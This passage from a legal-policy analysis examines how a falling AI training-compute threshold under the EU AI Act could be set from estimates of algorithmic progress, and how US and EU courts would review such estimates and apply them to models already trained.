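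Changing the threshold during a training run raises a further problem. In *Sofrimport* (C-152/88), decided in 1990, the Commission had stopped imports of Chilean apples while a French importer's cargo was already at sea. The importer won the case and damages because the Commission had failed to consider goods in transit, which an EU regulation required it to do. The AI Act has no similar clause for models in training, so a developer halfway through a run would have a weaker claim than the importer unless the legislature or the delegated act added such a clause.

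### Models overtaken by a falling threshold

A threshold that keeps falling will eventually reach models that were below it when their developers trained them. If it starts at T0 and halves every h years, it reaches a model trained with C operations after this many years:

t = h × log₂(T0 / C)

If the threshold started at 10^25 FLOP and halved every year, it would fall to the level of a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP after one year, one trained with 2 × 10^24 after about 2.3 years and one trained with 10^24 after about 3.3 years.

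EU law would not treat lowering the threshold as retroactive if the new duties applied only from the date of the change. In *Butterfly Music* (C-60/98, 1999), an Italian company had produced a CD of recordings whose rights had expired. A directive then extended the period of protection, which revived the rights. The Court held that the change did not affect sales the company had already made, but could stop it from making more. It accepted an Italian law that gave such companies only a short period to sell their remaining stock. Similarly, the Commission could not fine a provider for failing to evaluate a model while the model was exempt, but a provider that kept the model on the market after the threshold fell would owe the duties from then on.

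The provider would still have a good argument for time to adjust. In *Berlington Hungary* (C-98/14), a 2015 case about a law that abruptly banned slot machines outside casinos, the Court held that a legislature revoking business licences must provide a long enough transition period or reasonable compensation. The case is not an exact match, because a falling compute threshold adds duties without revoking a licence, but a small provider that could not afford to comply might have to withdraw its model.

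The AI Act shows how a transition could work. When its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, it gave providers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply. A two-year transition would be awkward for a threshold that halves every year, because the threshold would halve twice more before a newly covered provider had to comply. A few months would probably be enough for evaluations and security measures on a model still in use.

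Open models are harder to deal with because a provider cannot recall copies of published weights or control how people protect them. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, so a provider could lose the exemption years after publishing the weights.

The Act also requires notice to the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. If the threshold fell on a fixed schedule, anyone who finished a model of 10^24 FLOP would already know that the threshold would reach that level in a few years. Read literally, the Act might then require notice long before the related duties begin. A drafter should make the two weeks run from the date on which the lower threshold applies.

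The strongest argument against covering overtaken models is that the threshold falls because new training methods are better, while the old models stay the same. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP when the threshold is 10^25. Two years later, methods are four times as efficient, so the threshold is 2.5 × 10^24. A new model trained with that much compute is as capable as a 10^25 model was at the start. The old model is now at twice the threshold, even though its capability hasn't changed and was never enough to be covered.

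The provider could argue that the law treats different situations alike, which the principle of equal treatment forbids without an objective reason. It might lose, because EU courts give the legislature a wide margin, as they did in *Amazon*, and the AI Act lets providers rebut the presumption. The law could avoid the problem by freezing the threshold for each model at the start of training, much as California's SB 1047 would have frozen computing prices. The model's compute would then be compared with a threshold based on the methods of the same period.

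## Can an estimate of algorithmic progress survive review?

Even if a legislature has validly told an agency to re-estimate algorithmic progress and lower the compute threshold to match, any developer just above the new threshold has a reason to challenge the estimate. Researchers disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress far more than statisticians disagree about prices or population. Courts in both the United States and the EU accept uncertain predictions, but they have rejected official figures when the agency failed to address reasons to doubt them.

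### The estimates

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They found that between 2012 and 2023 the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an interval of roughly five to 14 months. If a threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and follows that rate for three years:

T(3) = 10^26 × 2^(−36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10^24

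The result is 6.8 × 10^23 with a halving time of five months and 1.7 × 10^25, or 25 times as high, with 14 months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, still cited a 2024 study for its rate. Anson Ho, the first author of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, has since moved to a much faster one. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from a group that tracks AI trends, he guesses that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The same sum then gives:

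T(3) = 10^26 / 10^3 = 10^23

The interval now runs from 8 × 10^20 to 1.25 × 10^25, so the top is more than 15,000 times the bottom. A single A100 chip could perform 8 × 10^20 operations in just over four weeks.

New evidence has not settled the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed no later estimate in late November 2026. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI research could accelerate itself and found that the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. Existing estimates of that rate differed by an order of magnitude.

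### How researchers arrive at a number

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses trend lines to track the least training compute any model had used to reach each level of capability. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 60-fold fall a year, but the weights are subjective. The median is 16-fold, according to Epoch AI. After three years, a threshold updated using the average would be more than 50 times lower than one updated using the median.

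Trend lines based on few models can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve 240-million-fold in a year.

The other main method fits a statistical model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts 179 models on one scale of capability, C, and relates it to training compute, F:

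C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a factor of about six per year.

The estimate depends almost entirely on k, which the researchers could estimate from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Two families imply gains of fourfold and fivefold a year, and the third implies 20-fold. The researchers were suspicious of the third but had no strong reason to leave it out. An agency would also have to decide whether to include it. After three years, a fourfold annual gain gives a threshold of 1.6 × 10^24, while a 20-fold gain gives 1.25 × 10^22.

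Some estimates agree more closely, but they do not all measure the same thing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that algorithms improve about threefold a year, very close to the 2024 figure, but it derived this from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists these two results with a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. An agency could not treat the three as independent measurements of training compute.

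| Source | Basis | Yearly fall in compute | 10^26 threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model of pre-training | about 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices for running open models | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model of many tests | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's best guess from the literature | 10-fold | 10^23 |
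| MIRI | Weighted average of trend lines | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 |

All of these estimates share some weaknesses. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Researchers also have little public data on post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason or follow instructions, although developers now put much of their effort there. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at real work, which makes progress look faster than it is.

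### Gains that depend on scale

The index formula divides the starting threshold by one number, A(t), as though better methods helped every training run equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training small models with older and newer methods. The 2024 study had implied a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023, but at small scales the experiments and the wider literature could explain less than 100-fold.

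Most of the difference seems to come from developers' switch, starting around 2017, from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute. According to Epoch AI, the measured advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

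The estimate therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if researchers compare new models with a method older than the Transformer, the Transformer's growing advantage can look like a steady flow of new discoveries. The same series of modern models improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but shows no improvement when compared with ordinary Transformers. An agency that used the LSTM comparison would lower a 10^26 threshold to 2.3 × 10^25 in three years, whereas the Transformer comparison would leave it unchanged.

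The natural baseline for a legal index is the best set of methods available when the law took effect, because A(t) is supposed to measure progress since then. The agency should also measure the gain near the threshold. This is the hard part because the threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred million times the largest amount used in the experiments, about 10^18 FLOP. An agency would have to extrapolate or rely on developers' own records.

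The word "algorithmic" could also cause disputes. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared the gains from better model designs and better training data, using methods and data from 2019 to 2025, and attributed most of the progress to the data. If a statute required an agency to measure "improvements in algorithms", a developer could argue that gains from cleaner data do not count. A statute that referred to the total fall in the training compute needed would avoid this argument.

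### Which test, and whose skill?

A reproduction-cost rule needs all of this, and the agency must also decide what counts as matching the reference model, M, and how skilled a developer to imagine. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows how much each choice matters, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

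They first estimated the progress that all developers shared. Between the earliest and latest of three periods, the compute needed for a given score fell 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 11-fold on a test of difficult mathematics. If M needed 10^26 FLOP at the start, the threshold would be 1.3 × 10^25 based on MMLU-Pro and 9 × 10^24 based on the mathematics test.

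Developers' skill made a larger difference. By the same estimates, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. If a small developer needed 10^26 FLOP to match M, a developer as efficient as DeepSeek would need 4.3 × 10^25, and one as efficient as Microsoft would need 1.7 × 10^24. These ratios come mostly from much smaller models and may not hold at 10^26 FLOP, but the agency would still have to assume some level of skill.

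Naming a developer would not settle the question. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The estimate also depends on which developers are included. The least compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers, but almost 8,000-fold when smaller ones were included.

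A legislature could leave less to dispute by specifying the tests and a percentile of developer skill. For example, it could tell the agency to assume a developer as efficient as the median company that trained a model above 10^25 FLOP in the previous year. If the statute specifies only "a developer", the agency has to make a policy choice that changes the estimate by a factor of 60 or more, and then defend that choice as a measurement.

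### How American courts review predictions

Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its action, but it need not prove that its prediction is correct. Judges are especially reluctant to interfere when the subject is technical.

The leading case is *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, although nobody had yet built a permanent store. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption, and Justice O'Connor wrote that a court reviewing predictions "at the frontiers of science" must generally be "at its most deferential". The commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere in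 the same analysis.

That is very helpful to an agency estimating algorithmic progress, because neither a wide interval nor a rival estimate by itself makes its estimate unlawful. But the commission won partly because it had admitted what it did not know. An agency that stated an 8.3-fold gain as fact would give up that advantage.

The limits of deference are clearer in the D.C. Circuit's *Appalachian Power Co. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2001). The EPA had set limits on nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and needed to predict how much fuel power plants in each state would burn in 2007. It started from actual fuel use in 1995 or 1996 and added growth. The growth rates came from a computer model of 2001 to 2010, but the agency applied them to 1996 to 2007.

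The court accepted the model. Some states had offered their own forecasts, which might have been better, but the EPA could prefer one consistent method for everyone. The court did not accept the growth rates, however. In Michigan and West Virginia, plants had already burned more fuel in 1998 than the EPA predicted for 2007. The agency had also used different growth rates to estimate the cost of the rule, without a convincing reason. The judges said the EPA might be right but had to explain why, and they sent the growth rates back to the agency. The D.C. Circuit (2001) did the same in a companion case a month later.

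The EPA kept all its growth rates and explained them better. It showed that fuel use had fallen for several years at a time in the past, and that running the model for extra years would have required simplifying other parts of it. Actual fuel use also helped the agency's case, because by 2001 Michigan's plants were burning 8.7% less than the prediction for 2007. The agency won in the D.C. Circuit in *State of West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004).

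An agency that sets compute thresholds could easily repeat the mistakes that lost the first case. Suppose it adopts the tenfold rate and lowers the threshold to 10^23 FLOP after three years, but nobody has matched a 10^26 FLOP model with less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer whose model used 2 × 10^23 FLOP would point to that record, much as the power companies pointed to 1998. The agency might have an answer, for instance that developers have stopped trying to rebuild old models, but it would have to give that answer when it set the threshold. It would repeat the other mistake if it used a threefold rate to predict how many companies the rule will burden and a tenfold rate to set the threshold.

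### Signals from the present Supreme Court

Two recent decisions suggest different answers. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the EPA had written a smog plan for 23 states and based its limits on which controls were cost-effective across the group. Courts then removed 12 of the states from the plan, at least temporarily. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend the plan because the EPA had probably failed to explain why the same limits still made sense for the remaining states. Commenters had raised this problem before the rule was final.

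An index would be open to this kind of attack if its data changed. Suppose the agency adopts a formula based on records from ten developers, and the three most efficient stop supplying them. The measured gain might shrink even though methods have not got worse. The agency should explain in the original rule what it will do if data go missing, particularly if anyone has asked about this.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) is much friendlier to agencies. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah, and opponents said the board should have studied the effects of the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Court ruled for the board without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion told judges to defer to an agency's predictive and scientific judgements within a broad zone of reasonableness. But the statute in that case requires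 only an environmental study, while a compute threshold determines who owes legal duties.

The two rulings are compatible. The Court gives agencies considerable freedom to choose among uncertain answers, but less when they leave a serious objection unanswered. A challenge to an efficiency estimate would therefore probably focus on whether the agency answered the comments it received. A developer would submit the trend lines, the alternative values of k and the evidence on scale as comments, and later ask the court to check whether the agency had replied to each.

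### Manifest errors in the EU

EU courts use a similar test. When the Commission makes a complex scientific assessment, judges ask whether it made a manifest error and whether it considered all the relevant factors. They may not replace its scientific judgement with their own. A long dispute over titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and many other products, shows how hard it is to review an assessment without redoing it.

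According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), France proposed in 2016 that the EU classify titanium dioxide as carcinogenic when inhaled. A scientific committee at the European Chemicals Agency agreed. In 2019 the Commission adopted a delegated regulation that listed certain powders as suspected carcinogens, and manufacturers, importers and others sued.

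Much depended on one study, in which animals that inhaled the powder developed lung tumours. The companies argued that the animals' lungs had been overloaded, which would make the results unreliable. To check this, the committee used the density of single particles to calculate how much space the powder took up. But the particles tend to clump together, and clumps take up more space.

The General Court annulled the classification in 2022. Weimer and Morvillo, in *Out of balance*, objected that the court had exceeded the limited review judges should give to technical decisions. In August 2025 the Court of Justice partly agreed. It said the General Court should not have decided for itself whether the committee's density figure was appropriate, but it upheld the annulment because the committee had not taken the clumping into account.

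The distinction is thin, since a judge must accept some science to say that clumping was relevant, but it gives the Commission fairly clear guidance on compute. A court should not annul a threshold because it thinks the efficiency gain was 12-fold when the Commission found eightfold. It could annul one if the Commission measured gains on small models and applied them to models trained with 10^25 FLOP without considering that gains may depend on scale.

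The Commission also could not safely ignore distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger one's outputs. If it counted the small model as evidence that training needs less compute, it would leave out the compute used to train the larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early model that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of that model's training compute. The Commission could include or exclude distilled models, but it would have to show that it had considered how they differ from other models.

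The titanium dioxide classification was unlawful, but it stayed in force until August 2025, almost six years after the Commission adopted it. Under the EU courts' rules, the annulment of a regulation takes effect only after any appeal has failed. A developer would likewise have to comply with the duties until the appeals ended.

### What the agency should publish

In both legal systems, an agency stands a better chance in court if it publishes its data and reasoning before anyone sues. For an efficiency estimate, the first step is to list every model the agency considered, with its training compute, its test scores and the reason for leaving any model out. Where a developer's compute is secret, the agency could publish a rounded figure and let independent reviewers see the exact one. It should release all of this before the comment period closes. In the 2004 case, the EPA wrongly added documents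 after its comment period, and that objection failed only because the challengers could not show a substantial likelihood that comments would have changed the rule.

The method should be specific enough for an outsider to repeat the calculation. It should state the baseline date, the scale at which the agency measures gains, the tests used, and how it treats distilled models, post-training and better data. These choices changed the estimates above by factors of ten or more. The agency should use the same method when it estimates costs, or explain the difference.

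The agency should then report an interval and show how the result changes under other reasonable assumptions. In the LLaMA example, it would publish the threshold for each of the three values of k and explain why it preferred one or averaged them. It should also check its previous estimate against models released since. If last year's figure implied that developers could match M with 10^24 FLOP, but none has done so with less than 10^25, the agency should disclose the discrepancy before a challenger points it out.

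Finally, the agency needs a rule for choosing one value from the interval, and it should adopt that rule before it knows the result. Otherwise a challenger could say that officials picked whichever value covered the companies they wanted to cover. On Epoch AI's figures, always using the slow end would halve the threshold every year, while the central guess would divide it by ten and the fast end by 50.

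None of these choices is purely scientific. Choosing the slow end of the range protects developers from duties they may not deserve, while choosing the fast end reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model. Congress or the EU legislature should therefore choose in the statute. If it does not, some case law in both the United States and the EU supports caution. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, three Supreme Court justices said that a safety agency may use conservative assumptions backed by reputable science. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), decided in 2002, the EU's lower court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists were unsure of the danger, but it also held that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough.

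The fast end of the range would be the hardest to defend with today's evidence. It would lower the threshold to 8 × 10^20 FLOP after three years, and an agency would struggle to show that anyone could match a 10^26 FLOP model with so little compute. The slow end would be much easier to defend in court, because almost every published estimate supports at least that much progress. A limit on each yearly change, like the one in the 1922 tariff, would also make a central estimate easier to defend.

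The rule should also specify whether the threshold can rise again. Suppose the agency estimates a 1,000-fold gain after three years and sets the threshold at 10^23. A year later, it uses better data to revise its estimate of the total gain to 300-fold. Under the index formula, the threshold should rise to 3.3 × 10^23, which would release some developers that had already begun to comply. If the agency refused to raise it, it would be defending a number that its own evidence contradicted.
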